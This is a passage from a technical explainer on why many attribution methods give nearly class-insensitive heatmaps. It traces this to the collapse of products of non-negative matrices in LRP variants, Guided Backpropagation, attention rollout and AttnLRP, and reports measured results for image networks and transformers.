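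The signals $(1,0)$ and $(0,1)$ are infinitely far apart in Hilbert's metric, so a contraction factor alone gives no finite bound on their distance after a layer. *Hyperbolic contractivity and the Hilbert metric on probability measures* (2023) derives a sharper inequality that covers them. If the distance is $D$ before the layer and $d$ after it, then $\tanh(d/4) \le \tanh(\Delta/4)\tanh(D/4)$. For $P$ and these two signals, both sides are equal at every layer. After ten layers $\tanh(d/4)$ is 1/59,049, the same ratio as in the direct calculation.

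Unlike the theorems on random products, this bound does not require the layers to be random, independent or alike, so it applies to trained networks. It also barely depends on the input, because the activation $h_i$ multiplies a whole row of $Z_l^+$ and the denominator divides a whole column, so both cancel in $\Delta$. Only the positive part of the weights between active neurons remains.

A single zero entry makes $\Delta$ infinite and the factor one. Every negative weight puts a zero in $Z_l^+$, so the bound is useless for a single trained layer, but it works for blocks of layers. In a product of two dense layers with 4,096 neurons, each entry sums hundreds of positive terms, so zeros are very unlikely.

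### Why width speeds up the collapse

Suppose an $N \times N$ matrix has independent positive entries with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $s$. Each entry of the outgoing signal adds up $N$ terms, so the part that all signals share grows by a factor of about $\mu N$. For the difference between two signals with the same sum, the averages cancel and only the fluctuations remain, which grow by about $s\sqrt N$. Relative to the shared part, each layer therefore shrinks the difference by a factor of about

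$$\frac{\mu\sqrt N}{s} .$$

The exponent gap is the logarithm of this number, so it increases with width, unlike the gap for weights that average zero.

Birkhoff's bound is for the worst case, so it doesn't account for this averaging. If the entries are drawn uniformly between 1 and 2, the bound guarantees that differences shrink at least 3-fold per layer at any width, but with 4,096 neurons they shrink about 330-fold.

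For the positive part of Gaussian weights, where half of the entries are zero, each layer of this width shrinks a difference by a factor of about 44. Unequal activations reduce this factor because strongly active neurons dominate the sums. If the activations look like a Gaussian with its negative half set to zero, the factor falls to about 25. Six such layers still shrink a difference by a factor of more than a hundred million, which is more than single precision can resolve.

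Sixt and colleagues simulated chains of matrix multiplications with the layer sizes of VGG-16, treating its kernels as 1×1. The product of positive matrices approached rank one exponentially fast, and setting half of the entries to zero slowed this only slightly. After seven multiplications, the product's columns pointed in the same direction to within floating-point precision.

### Measurements in image networks

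They then measured cosine similarity convergence (CSC) in a small network with four convolutional and two dense layers, trained on CIFAR-10, and in VGG-16 and ResNet-50, both trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. They used 200 images, which gave 1,000 backward paths.

Every modified rule except the basic relevance rule (LRP-z) and DeepLIFT reached a cosine of at least 0.99, although one extreme setting of LRP-αβ converged less strongly on VGG-16. The z+ rule was among the fastest to converge. Its median cosine was above $1 - 10^{-6}$ even in the six-layer network, so this convergence doesn't require a very deep network.

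Another test used the structural similarity index (SSIM) to compare heatmaps for the correct class and a randomly chosen one. SSIM is based on local brightness, contrast and structure, and equals 1 for identical images. It was very close to 1 for the rules that had collapsed and between 0.4 and 0.8 for the others. The nearly identical cat and spaniel heatmaps described earlier came from the z+ rule.

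Sixt and colleagues also discuss why so few people had noticed the fault. People have no correct heatmap to compare with, so they can easily blame the network for an odd explanation. Most images in the standard collections also show a single object, and a heatmap that outlines this object looks right for any class. The fault may do little harm in some applications. Their example is brain scans for Alzheimer's disease, where local low-level features are predictive and an image contains no competing evidence.

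### Adding negative contributions back

LRP-αβ keeps the negative contributions but weights them separately:

$$R_{l-1} = \left(\alpha Z_l^+ - \beta Z_l^-\right) R_l, \qquad \alpha - \beta = 1 .$$

Here $Z_l^-$ holds the negative contributions, normalized by their own sum. Setting $\beta = 0$ gives the z+ rule. The common choice $\alpha = 2$, $\beta = 1$ produces many negative entries but still collapsed in the measurements.

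The width argument explains why. The columns still sum to one, so the entries have a positive average of $1/N$. For Gaussian weights and equal activations, the standard deviation of the entries is $\sqrt{\pi(\alpha^2+\beta^2) - 1}\,/N$, and each layer shrinks differences by a factor of

$$\sqrt{\frac{N}{\pi(\alpha^2+\beta^2) - 1}} .$$

| Rule | 4,096 neurons | 512 neurons | 64 neurons |
|---|---|---|---|
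| $\alpha = 1,\ \beta = 0$ (z+) | 44 | 15 | 5.5 |
| $\alpha = 2,\ \beta = 1$ | 17 | 5.9 | 2.1 |
| $\alpha = 5,\ \beta = 4$ | 5.7 | 2.0 | 0.7 |

Where the factor is below 1, differences outgrow the shared part and this mechanism no longer causes collapse. Unequal activations lower all the factors by about another 1.8. This roughly matches what Sixt and colleagues found for $\alpha = 5$, $\beta = 4$. The rule still converged considerably on ResNet-50 but less on VGG-16, and its heatmaps were noisier.

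Conserving the total is not enough to cause collapse. The basic rule's columns also sum to one, but it divides by the net sum, in which positive and negative contributions largely cancel. Dividing by this small number makes the entries large and mixed in sign, so their average no longer dominates.

### Deep Taylor Decomposition and PatternAttribution

Deep Taylor Decomposition uses the z+ rule wherever a layer's input is non-negative, as it is after a ReLU. Pixels can be negative after preprocessing, so the first layer needs another rule. For pixels between a lower limit $l_i$ and an upper limit $u_i$, the contribution of pixel $i$ is

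$$x_i w_{ij} - l_i w_{ij}^+ - u_i w_{ij}^- = (x_i - l_i)\,w_{ij}^+ + (x_i - u_i)\,w_{ij}^- ,$$

where $w_{ij}^-$ is the negative part of the weight. Both terms on the right are non-negative, because the last one multiplies two numbers that are at most zero. Every matrix in the chain is thus non-negative, and the method collapses like the z+ rule.

PatternNet and PatternAttribution do not restrict signs. They start from the observation that a layer's input mixes signal with noise, and that a neuron's weights partly serve to cancel the noise. For a neuron with weight vector $w$, they estimate the direction of the signal from the covariance matrix $C$ of the layer's inputs:

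$$a = \frac{C w}{w^T C w} .$$

PatternNet sends signals back through these patterns instead of the weights. Multiplying a vector by $C$ is one step of power iteration, which turns the vector toward the leading eigenvector of $C$, so the patterns of all neurons in a layer turn toward the same direction. In almost all layers of VGG-16, the pattern matrix's largest singular value was more than six times its second largest.

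PatternAttribution multiplies each weight by the matching pattern entry. Sixt and colleagues could not prove that the resulting chain collapses, but in their measurements it collapsed exponentially, though more slowly than PatternNet. One possible reason is that, since $w^T a = 1$, the products $w_k a_k$ add up to one for every neuron, as the columns of LRP-αβ do. Their positive average could create the same kind of shared direction. Sixt and colleagues used only one set of patterns, so the measured collapse may not occur with others.

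### DeepLIFT and its ablation

DeepLIFT explains the difference between the output for an image and the output for a reference, such as a blurred copy of the image. It tracks positive and negative relevance as two separate vectors, $r^+$ and $r^-$. For neurons whose activation is higher than in the reference, the rule for a linear layer is

$$r^+_{l-1} = (W_l^+)^T r^+_l + (W_l^-)^T r^-_l ,$$

and the rule for negative relevance has the corresponding form. Positive relevance can therefore come from negative relevance through a negative weight. This exchange between the two vectors brings back the subtraction that the z+ rule removes.

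To test whether the exchange matters, Sixt and colleagues removed it, so that positive relevance passed only through positive weights and negative relevance only through negative ones. Each chain then consists of matrices with a single sign, and the product of two non-positive matrices is non-negative, so both chains should collapse. Both collapsed about as fast as the z+ rule does, although numerical problems spoiled the values for the first layers of ResNet-50. This is strong evidence for the matrix explanation, because the test changes one part of a method that otherwise works.

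### Composite and contrastive variants

Composite LRP uses the basic rule in the dense layers and LRP-αβ in the convolutional ones. In VGG-16, its heatmaps change when the late weights are randomized. But the random signals stay different only in the dense layers and start to converge as soon as LRP-αβ is applied. The dense layers can change how bright one region of the image is relative to another, but not which details stand out within a region.

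ResNet-50 gains less. It has a single dense layer, and the average pooling before that layer gives every position of the last feature map the same backward signal. The last convolutional layers work on a grid of only 7×7 positions, which a few stacked 3×3 kernels cover completely, so the collapse is global again.

Contrastive Excitation Backpropagation changes only the final dense layer. It replaces that layer's matrix with $Z^+ - N^+$, where $N^+$ is the z+ matrix for the same weights with reversed signs. Every column in both matrices sums to one, so the signal that leaves this layer sums to zero. A fully collapsed chain multiplies $c$ by the signal's sum, so it would return zero. The heatmap therefore shows only the part that has not yet collapsed, enlarged by rescaling. Contrastive LRP, which subtracts two normalized heatmaps, relies on the same cancellation. Both methods can separate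 classes while the collapse is only local, as in the convolutional part of VGG-16. Sixt and colleagues expect the heatmaps to become insensitive to the class again if the network has more dense layers.

### SplitLRP

The same fault appeared in SplitLRP, a method from *Hidden Monotonicity* (Zimmermann and Loho, 2026). The method uses the identity $\max(a - b, 0) = \max(a, b) - b$ to rewrite a trained ReLU network as the difference of two networks with non-negative weights, which keeps the output unchanged. It then applies the basic relevance rule to the rewritten network. Because the weights are non-negative, nothing cancels in the denominator, so the rule produces non-negative matrices like those of the z+ rule.

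Randomizing the last three layers of VGG-16 left the ranking of SplitLRP's heatmap scores almost unchanged. The Spearman correlation between the scores before and after, which compares only their ranking, was between 0.999 and 1.000 for SplitLRP, compared with 0.274 for DeepLIFT and 0.082 for gradient times input. SSIM for SplitLRP was much lower, between 0.45 and 0.56. The two results are compatible, because changing the brightness or contrast of a heatmap can lower SSIM without changing the ranking.

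Zimmermann and Loho attribute the result to exploding gradients, caused by multiplying many non-negative weights, but the collapse of non-negative products explains it more directly. Growth alone can't be the cause, because equal growth in all directions would leave the proportions of the signal unchanged. SplitLRP also normalizes relevance at every layer, so its total does not explode. Two of Zimmermann and Loho's other methods, SplitCAM and SplitGrad, subtract an offset from the backward signal at each layer and were more sensitive to the randomized weights, with correlations between 0.10 and 0.73.

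### Whether plain gradients are safe

Sixt and colleagues state without qualification that the gradient does not converge to a rank-one matrix, but their measurements support this only for networks of up to about 50 layers. The claim is false for random networks of fixed width and unlimited depth, because products of random matrices normally converge to rank one whatever the signs of their entries. For Gaussian layers with ReLU and 512 neurons, the ratio of the gradient's two largest singular values would take about 2,400 layers to grow a hundredfold, compared with about two layers under the z+ rule.

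As Sixt and colleagues argue, negative relevance matters because it removes the mechanism that forces non-negative chains to collapse so quickly. But it does not guarantee that a particular network's gradients keep their information. Measurements on Llama 3.1 8B suggest that training can also narrow a gradient chain at ordinary depths.

### Guided Backpropagation and alignment with the input

Matrix products cannot explain Guided Backpropagation, because its steps are nonlinear:

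$$s_{l-1} = W_l^T M_l\,(s_l)^+ .$$

DeconvNet does the same without the mask $M_l$. RectGrad keeps only the entries whose product with the neuron's activation exceeds a threshold. All three reached cosines of at least 0.99 in the measurements.

Rectification itself causes part of the convergence. Two independent Gaussian signals have an average cosine of zero, which rises to $1/\pi \approx 0.32$ when their negative entries are set to zero. With wide random layers, the cosine would reach about 0.92 after 15 rectifications, the number of ReLUs in VGG-16. This convergence is slower than under the z+ rule and is not exponential.

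Nie, Zhang and Patel (2018), in *A Theoretical Explanation for Perplexing Behaviors of Backpropagation-based Visualizations*, identified the direction on which these signals converge. They proved that in a network with one random convolutional layer and many filters, Guided Backpropagation approximately returns the input image, whichever class is being explained. A random filter is active when it has a positive dot product with the image patch. Averaging the active filters cancels their components perpendicular to the patch and leaves the patch itself. Guided Backpropagation has this effect because the rectified signals from above give the active filters non-negative weights. An ordinary gradient weights the filters with random signs, which produces noise.

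This averaging needs many more filters than each filter has inputs. For 3×3 filters on a colour image, Nie and colleagues estimate that about a thousand are enough for an error below 0.1. Each neuron in a dense layer takes the whole image as input, so a dense layer needs far more neurons. On small images, a dense layer with 70,000 neurons recovered the picture less well than a convolutional layer with 64 filters.

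In trained networks, Guided Backpropagation recovers the input image only partially. The first layers respond to edges, so patches without edges disappear from the heatmap. Nie and colleagues altered a picture of a panda slightly so that VGG-16 classified it as a "busby", a fur hat. The gradient changed greatly, but the Guided Backpropagation heatmap stayed almost the same. Randomizing only the dense layers also made little difference to the heatmap.

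Zheng, Sang and Xu (2025), in *Unifying Perplexing Behaviors in Modified BP Attributions through Alignment Perspective*, extend this account to RectGrad, the z+ rule and Deep Taylor Decomposition. They show that each rule, by removing terms, increases the signal's inner product with the layer's input activations. For a single hidden layer whose random weights favour no direction, the heatmap again approximates the input. A second theorem, for orthogonal weight vectors of equal length, shows that a signal aligned with one layer's activations produces better alignment in the layer below than a random signal does. They conclude that randomizing late weights changes the heatmap little because alignment still passes from layer to layer.

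### Which observations separate the two explanations

For the z+ rule, the matrix and alignment accounts make similar predictions. The matrix account explains why all signals end in one direction, and the alignment account explains which direction. In a wide dense layer with random weights and a non-negative input, $R_i$ is $x_i$ times a sum over thousands of neurons, and this sum is nearly the same for every $i$. The heatmap is therefore close to a rescaled copy of the input and is the same for every class.

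Of the two explanations, only alignment applies to Guided Backpropagation and its relatives, as Sixt and colleagues accept. The matrix account is still needed for PatternNet, which removes no negative terms.

Zheng and colleagues offer a test that they think favours alignment. They deleted most of the weights in the top layers instead of randomizing them, keeping 0.25 percent of the input neurons in the dense layer. The heatmaps then lost much of their content. They argue that the matrix account predicts no change, whatever happens to the top layers. That prediction follows only if the lower layers have collapsed globally. In the convolutional part of VGG-16 the collapse is largely local, so deleting nearly all connections from the dense layers could leave many regions of the image with no relevance to distribute. The result rules out complete insensitivity to late weights, but it is consistent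 with the matrix account.

Their other test was of a third explanation, from Binder and colleagues, that a few large activations dominate the heatmap and survive randomization. For this test, they sent back signals only from the largest 10 percent of a layer's activations, then only from the smallest 10 percent of the nonzero ones. The heatmaps differed when the signals started in an early layer but not when they started in a late one. This is evidence against large activations as the cause, but it doesn't help choose between the other two explanations, which both predict it.

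Trained networks provide better evidence. Zheng and colleagues found that heatmaps resemble the input much less in the trained VGG-16 than in a randomly initialized one, yet the cosines of at least 0.99 come from trained networks. Signals can therefore end up in the same direction even when that direction is not close to the input, so resemblance to the input does not explain why a heatmap is insensitive to the class.

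One could test this directly by varying the alignment. Zheng and colleagues found that drawing each weight uniformly between $-1$ and 1, instead of from a Gaussian, weakens the alignment for all of these rules. If collapse makes the z+ rule insensitive, its heatmaps for two classes should remain nearly identical in a network with uniform weights, even though they look less like the image.

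## Multiplying attention maps, and relevance rules for transformers

Attention weights are never negative, so multiplying the attention maps of successive layers leads to the same kind of collapse as the z+ rule. Attention rollout, a popular way to explain transformers, multiplies the maps this way. Some newer relevance rules for transformers keep negative contributions, so collapse is no longer guaranteed, but it can still happen.

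In attention layer $l$, each token receives a weighted average of the value vectors of the tokens it attends to. A token's value vector is its hidden vector multiplied by a trained matrix. The attention weights form a matrix $A_l$ whose entry $(i,j)$ is the share of token $i$'s attention that goes to token $j$, so each row sums to one. A layer usually has several attention heads, each with its own weights, and rollout normally averages the weights across heads.

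Abnar and Zuidema (2020), in *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers*, account for the skip connection by averaging each attention matrix with the identity. They then multiply all layers:

$$R = \tilde A_L \cdots \tilde A_1, \qquad \tilde A_l = \tfrac12 I + \tfrac12 A_l .$$

Row $i$ of $R$ contains the scores of the input tokens for token $i$'s final vector. To explain a language model's next word, one reads the row of the last token.

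### Why the rows become equal

The rows of every factor sum to one, and therefore so do the rows of $R$. Biccari, Huang and Zuazua (2026), in *Interior interpretability with attention rollout*, measure how much the rows differ with Dobrushin's coefficient, which is half of the largest total absolute difference between two rows:

$$\kappa(P) = \tfrac12 \max_{i,k} \sum_j |P_{ij} - P_{kj}| .$$

It is 0 if all rows are equal and 1 if two rows put their weight on entirely different tokens. It also equals one minus the smallest overlap between two rows, in the same sense of overlap as for the columns of the z+ matrices. The coefficient of a product is at most the product of the coefficients, which gives

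$$\kappa(R) \;\le\; \prod_l \kappa(\tilde A_l) \;\le\; \prod_l \frac{1 + \kappa(A_l)}{2} .$$

Let $E$ be the product of the early factors. The late factors supply weights $p$, and the final scores are $p^T E$, a weighted average of the rows of $E$. If these rows are equal, every average of them is the same, so late attention has no effect on the scores. With uniform attention, $\kappa(\tilde A_l)$ is ½, so $\kappa(E)$ is about 0.001 after ten early layers. The late layers can then move at most 0.1 percent of the total score between tokens, whatever they attend to.

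The identity in each factor limits the speed of collapse. Biccari and colleagues prove that, with many tokens, the coefficient of a single factor cannot fall much below ½. The bound also doesn't guarantee collapse. Softmax makes all attention weights positive, so $\kappa(A_l)$ is below 1 in every layer, but it can approach 1 with depth. If two tokens each give the other a share $1/(2l^2)$ of their attention in layer $l$, the coefficient of the product levels off at 0.36, and the two rows stay different at any depth.

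The collapse was fast in the transformers that Biccari and colleagues trained, which had 3 to 20 layers and predicted people's ages from 72 metabolic and clinical measurements, with one token per measurement. The coefficient of the average rollout matrix fell from 0.17 with 3 layers to 0.0000015 with 20, roughly halving with each added layer. A matrix averaged over many people can have more similar rows than one person's matrix, so individual explanations may have collapsed less. Predictions were about equally accurate at every depth.

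The row that all tokens end up sharing still depends on training. Its total absolute difference from a row of equal scores was about 0.15 in trained models and 0.02 in random ones. But its ranking of the 72 measurements had almost no correlation with the ranking from a gradient-based method, although the two rankings shared at least half of their top six measurements on average.

### Causal attention and the first token

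In most language models, attention is causal, which means that each token attends only to itself and earlier tokens. The first token can attend only to itself. If there are two tokens and the second gives half of its attention to the first, then

$$\tilde A = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ \tfrac14 & \tfrac34 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad \tilde A^L = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ 1 - 0.75^L & 0.75^L \end{pmatrix}.$$

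After 32 layers, the second token's own share is $0.75^{32}$, about 1 in 10,000. Rollout gives nearly the whole score to the first token, even if that token's content has no influence on the output. In this case, even the early layers' weights do not affect the shared row. Any fixed positive amount of attention to the first token leads to the same limit, because attention can move weight only backward through the text.

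Abnar and Zuidema developed rollout for transformers without causal attention and warned that it would favour initial tokens in causal ones. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025) proved in *On the Emergence of Position Bias in Transformers* how strong this effect is for causal attention layers without skip connections. If the trained matrices satisfy certain bounds, the combined weight on token $j$ after $L$ layers is at most proportional to $(1 - (j-1)\varepsilon)^L$ for some positive $\varepsilon$. The proof relies on the softmax, which gives every permitted token a nonzero weight, so every token places some weight on the first.

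Limiting attention to a window of recent tokens slows this convergence but does not change its endpoint. Many models also reduce attention to distant tokens, which counteracts the drift toward the start. Wu and colleagues find that if attention weights fall by a factor of $e^{-m}$ per position, the combined weight over $L$ layers peaks about $L/(e^m - 1)$ tokens back. With $m = 0.5$ and 32 layers, that is about 49 tokens, and each further layer moves the peak closer to the start.

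Trained language models do not concentrate all influence on the first token. Herasimchyk, Labryga and colleagues (2026), in *A Structural Theory of Position Bias in Transformers*, attribute this to skip connections. They replace rollout's fixed factor with $(1-\lambda_l) I + \lambda_l A_l$, where $\lambda_l$ is the strength of attention relative to the skip. Under bounds similar to those of Wu and colleagues, the weight collapses onto the first token if and only if the sum of the $\lambda_l$ grows without limit. Rollout uses ½ at every layer, so its weight collapses under these assumptions. In the two-token example, $\lambda_l = 0.1$ leaves the second token with 19 percent of the weight after 32 layers.

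They estimated $\lambda_l$ from the lengths of the vectors in the forward pass of ten language models with 3 to 176 billion parameters. They compared the predicted influence of each position with the length of the gradient there, averaged over many prompts. The distance between the two profiles is 0 if they are identical and 1 if all weight has to move from one end of the prompt to the other. For prompts of 256 tokens, the average distance was 0.60 with $\lambda_l$ fixed at ½ and 0.09 with the estimated values. The measured gradients were typically largest for early and recent tokens.

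With 2,048 tokens, the fixed ½ came close to the estimated values in three models with about 7 billion parameters, so its error also depends on the model and the prompt length. The main result is that gradients keep information about position that rollout loses. But the comparison used one output per prompt, so it didn't test whether the gradients for two outputs are alike.

### What rollout leaves out

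Even without collapse, rollout would miss most of the late computation, because it omits the value matrices, the MLPs (the feedforward blocks between attention layers), normalization and the final layer that computes the output scores. Replacing the last layer's value matrices or MLP with random numbers therefore leaves the rollout scores unchanged.

Rollout also omits the vector $c$, which selects the output to explain. *Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection* (2026) notes that rollout estimates each token's contribution without regard to which class has the highest score. For a given image, the heatmaps for "cat" and "dog" are therefore the same, even in a single-layer network.

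Rollout's early results were nevertheless promising. Abnar and Zuidema tested it on a six-layer model that predicted whether a verb should be singular or plural. Rollout's scores had a rank correlation of 0.71 with the effect of blanking out each token, compared with 0.29 for the last layer's raw attention. For a pretrained sentiment classifier, they compared the scores with input gradients instead, and the correlations were only 0.13 for rollout and 0.09 for raw attention.

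*AtMan* (2023) adapted rollout to causal models that generate text. In tests on images, the adapted rollout produced large artifacts at the last two image patches, perhaps because of the causal mask. Its average precision in locating objects was 43.6 percent, compared with 65.5 percent for *AtMan*'s own method, which changes the attention weights and measures the effect on the output.

Abnar and Zuidema also proposed attention flow, which treats attention weights as the capacities of pipes and computes the largest possible flow from each input token. The smallest weight on a path limits the flow along it, so the flow does not shrink at every layer as a product of weights would. The computing time for attention flow grows with the fourth power of the number of tokens, which makes it impractical for large language models.

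### When the tokens themselves become alike

Attention matrices are also multiplied together in the forward pass. With one head per layer and no skip connections or MLPs, the final token vectors are the rows of $A_L \cdots A_1 X W$, where $X$ holds the input vectors and $W$ is the product of the value matrices. As the rows of the attention product become equal, so do the token vectors. Dong, Cordonnier and Loukas analysed this effect, called rank collapse, in 2021, and Noci and colleagues linked it to vanishing gradients in 2022.

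Forward rank collapse makes different tokens alike, whereas backward collapse makes the explanations of different outputs alike. Either can happen without the other. Suppose a network only replaces each of its $n$ token vectors with their average, and two outputs read that average with weight vectors $c_1$ and $c_2$. All tokens become identical, but the outputs' gradients at every token are $c_1/n$ and $c_2/n$, which differ in direction as much as $c_1$ and $c_2$ do. Fernando and Guitchounts measured Jacobian products for isolated tokens in Llama and found that they narrowed strongly, even though there were no other tokens present that could become alike.

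Forward collapse does affect some gradients. Let $v_j$ be the value vector of token $j$, $o_i = \sum_j A_{ij} v_j$ the attention output for token $i$, and $s_i$ the backward signal that arrives there. The attention weights come from logits $Z_{ij}$, which measure how well token $i$'s query vector matches token $j$'s key vector. The derivative of the output $S$ with respect to a logit is

$$\frac{\partial S}{\partial Z_{ij}} = A_{ij}\,\langle s_i,\; v_j - o_i\rangle .$$

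If all tokens are identical, $v_j = o_i$ and this derivative is zero, because shifting attention between them does not change the output. The gradient can then pass only through the values and the skip connection.

*Is Random Attention Sufficient for Sequence Modeling?* (Dong, Noci and colleagues, 2025) introduces an attention layer that avoids rank collapse before training. The layer replaces the attention matrix with the identity plus small random numbers of both signs, shifted so that every row still sums to one. The paper proves that, as depth and width grow in proportion, the similarities between tokens approach a well-defined random process without rank collapse. Rows that sum to one are therefore not enough to cause collapse, just as conserving total relevance was not enough in the basic relevance rule.

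### Weighting attention by gradients

Chefer, Gur and Wolf (2021) brought the chosen output into rollout. In *Transformer Interpretability Beyond Attention Visualization*, they use the matrix

$$M_l = I + \operatorname{mean}_h \big(\nabla A_{l,h} \odot R_{l,h}\big)^+ .$$

Here $\nabla A_{l,h}$ is the gradient of the output with respect to the attention weights of head $h$, and $R_{l,h}$ is the relevance of those weights. The symbol $\odot$ denotes multiplication entry by entry, and the plus sign sets negative results to zero. The last step multiplies the $M_l$ across layers. *Better Explain Transformers by Illuminating Important Information* (2024) calls this a rollout of weighted attention relevance and applies it to selected heads.

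These matrices have no negative entries, so their product can still approach rank one. But the matrix for an early layer now contains a gradient backpropagated from the output, so the direction to which the product converges can change with the chosen output and the late weights. This is an exception to the earlier result that late weights affect an attribution only through the signal $s_k$.

The method is still only as sensitive as the gradients and relevances it uses. If both have collapsed before they reach an early layer, the weighted maps for two outputs differ there only in size and sign. These differences can still change the final scores, because size sets the map's strength relative to the identity matrix and sign can determine which entries are kept.

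### Conservative propagation and AttnLRP

Conservative propagation, which Ali and colleagues introduced in 2022, treats the attention weights as constants and sends relevance only through the values. For component $p$ of the vectors, the entry of the backward matrix from $o_i$ to $v_j$ is

$$\frac{A_{ij}\, v_{jp}}{o_{ip}} .$$

The entry is negative when $v_{jp}$ and $o_{ip}$ have opposite signs, and the rule keeps negative entries. The method also holds the normalization statistics fixed, as *Playing the Network Backward* notes. Arras and colleagues add that early implementations used relevance rules only inside the attention blocks. A full version also needs a rule for the activation functions in the MLPs, and the usual rule passes relevance unchanged from each function's output to its input.

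With one head per layer and no skip connections or MLPs, the chain splits into a product over tokens and a product over vector components. The product over tokens is $A_L \cdots A_1$, which can collapse as in rollout and leave each token with a weight $r_j$ that late attention barely affects. The product over components turns $c$ into a vector $w(c)$. The final score of token $j$ with input vector $x_j$ is

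$$r_j\,\langle w(c),\, x_j\rangle ,$$

so different outputs can still have different heatmaps unless the second product has collapsed too. With several heads, each head combines its own attention pattern with its own value matrix. Value matrices have entries of both signs, so non-negative attention weights no longer force a collapse.

Achtibat and colleagues introduced AttnLRP in 2024. It also sends relevance through the attention weights, and divides relevance equally whenever the network multiplies two quantities. You, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers*, write out its rules. Without the small stabilizing constants, they are

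$$R(v_{jp}) = \tfrac12\sum_i \frac{A_{ij}v_{jp}}{o_{ip}} R(o_{ip}), \qquad R(A_{ij}) = \tfrac12\sum_p \frac{A_{ij}v_{jp}}{o_{ip}} R(o_{ip}),$$

$$R(Z_{ij}) = Z_{ij}\Big(R(A_{ij}) - A_{ij}\sum_k R(A_{ik})\Big).$$

The query and the key then each receive half of the relevance of the logit.

Writing the relevance as activation times signal, $R(o_{ip}) = o_{ip}s_{ip}$, shows how close these rules are to the gradient. The last one becomes

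$$R(Z_{ij}) = \tfrac12\, Z_{ij}\, A_{ij}\,\langle s_i, v_j - o_i\rangle ,$$

which is half of the logit times its ordinary derivative. Within an attention layer, AttnLRP is therefore gradient times input with smaller weights on the three routes. *Transformer Is Inherently a Causal Learner* (2026) uses an implementation of this kind, a single backward pass with modified local derivatives.

| Method | Weight on values | Weight on queries | Weight on keys | Negative entries |
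|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient times input | 1 | 1 | 1 | Kept |
| Conservative propagation | 1 | 0 | 0 | Kept |
| AttnLRP | ½ | ¼ | ¼ | Kept |

### The γ parameter

The linear layers of a transformer need a relevance rule as well. The basic rule can produce noisy heatmaps, and a common remedy is the γ rule, which strengthens positive contributions before normalizing. With $z_{ij} = h_i w_{ij}$ for the contribution of neuron $i$ to neuron $j$, it is

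$$R_i = \sum_j \frac{z_{ij} + \gamma z_{ij}^+}{\sum_{i'} \left(z_{i'j} + \gamma z_{i'j}^+\right)}\, R_j .$$

The $\gamma$ rule equals the basic rule at $\gamma = 0$ and approaches z+ as $\gamma$ grows. Suppose a neuron receives contributions of $+5$ and $-4$. The basic rule assigns them 5 and $-4$ times the neuron's relevance. These shares become 2.8 and $-1.8$ at $\gamma = 0.25$, 1.7 and $-0.7$ at $\gamma = 1$, and 1.08 and $-0.08$ at $\gamma = 10$.

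In a wide layer with random weights, positive and negative contributions nearly balance, so the γ rule acts like LRP-αβ with $\alpha = (1+\gamma)/\gamma$ and $\beta = 1/\gamma$. A $\gamma$ of 1 corresponds to the common choice $\alpha = 2$, $\beta = 1$, and a $\gamma$ of 0.25 to $\alpha = 5$, $\beta = 4$. By the earlier estimate for 4,096 equally active neurons, each layer still shrinks the difference between two signals 17-fold at $\gamma = 1$ and 5.7-fold at $\gamma = 0.25$. The shrinking stops only when $\gamma$ is below roughly 0.04.

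Even a small $\gamma$ could therefore bring back collapse in a network that applies the rule in every layer. The estimate is less reliable for trained layers, where positive and negative contributions need not balance. Skip connections in a transformer also slow the collapse by passing part of the relevance around each block.

### Comparison with leaving tokens out

You et al. tested how well these rules predict the effect of removing a token. They first proved that AttnLRP can give two different explanations of the same function. For example, the product $x_1x_2x_3$ is 24 when the inputs are 2, 3 and 4. If the network multiplies $x_1$ and $x_2$ first, the inputs receive scores of 6, 6 and 12. If it multiplies $x_2$ and $x_3$ first, the scores are 12, 6 and 6. Setting any one input to zero lowers the output by 24, so the leave-one-out scores are equal. The AttnLRP scores differ because each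 multiplication between the output and an input halves the relevance that input receives.

In ordinary attention, the softmax between the two multiplications prevents this regrouping, so You et al. trained small attention networks without a softmax on images of handwritten digits. In these networks, multiplying queries and keys first gives the same output as multiplying keys and values first. The AttnLRP scores from the two versions had a correlation of 0.79 with each other, and correlations of 0.07 and $-0.07$ with the leave-one-out scores.

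Their main experiment used BERT-base, a 12-layer language model, trained further to classify the sentiment of short texts (SST) and film reviews (IMDB). They masked one token at a time and recorded the change in the predicted class's score. They also removed tokens in order of attribution score. The removal gap in the table compares removing the lowest-scoring tokens first with removing the highest-scoring first, and a larger gap is better.

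| Method | Correlation with leave-one-out, SST | Correlation with leave-one-out, IMDB | Removal gap, SST | Removal gap, IMDB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rollout | 0.08 | 0.04 | 0.35 | 1.47 |
| AttnLRP | 0.22 | 0.25 | 0.83 | 6.36 |
| Conservative propagation | 0.52 | 0.26 | 0.79 | 6.75 |

Conservative propagation matched leave-one-out much better than AttnLRP on the short texts, but the two rules were otherwise close. Switching a single layer from AttnLRP to conservative propagation helped most around layers 6 and 10 on SST. You et al. conclude that the softmax rule is a major source of error. However, the switch also doubles the weight of the value route relative to the skip connection, so the experiment does not establish which change helped.

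A high correlation with leave-one-out would not rule out collapse either. In a task with two opposing classes, evidence for one is mostly evidence against the other, and a fully collapsed chain can still represent this by reversing the sign of the explanation. A task with many possible outputs would be a better test.

### Evidence from language models

Nobody seems to have measured cosine similarity convergence (CSC) for conservative propagation or AttnLRP in a large language model. Sixt and colleagues measured CSC in image networks, and You and colleagues did not report it.

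The closest evidence comes from Golden's detached Jacobian, which also treats the attention weights as constants. Multiplying it by the input gives the same scores as conservative propagation if that method also covers the MLPs and treats their gates as constants. The detached Jacobian had a low stable rank on a few short prompts, which suggests that conservative propagation could give fairly similar explanations for different next words, even though it keeps negative contributions. This is weaker evidence about AttnLRP, which also uses the query and key routes that the detached Jacobian leaves out.

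## Averaging gradients over inputs and contexts

A collapsed product has one dominant direction, but that direction depends on the input because the ReLU masks, attention weights and normalization also vary with the input. Several popular tools average gradients over many inputs. Such an average can contain many directions even if every gradient in it has collapsed. It can also lose directions that are strong in every gradient.

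### Sums of rank-one matrices

Suppose the early layers of a network turn two inputs into $h_1 = \min(x_1, \tfrac12)$ and $h_2 = \max(x_2 - \tfrac12, 0)$, which takes only a few ReLUs. If both inputs are below ½, only $h_1$ responds to small changes. If both are above ½, only $h_2$ does. The two Jacobians and their mean are

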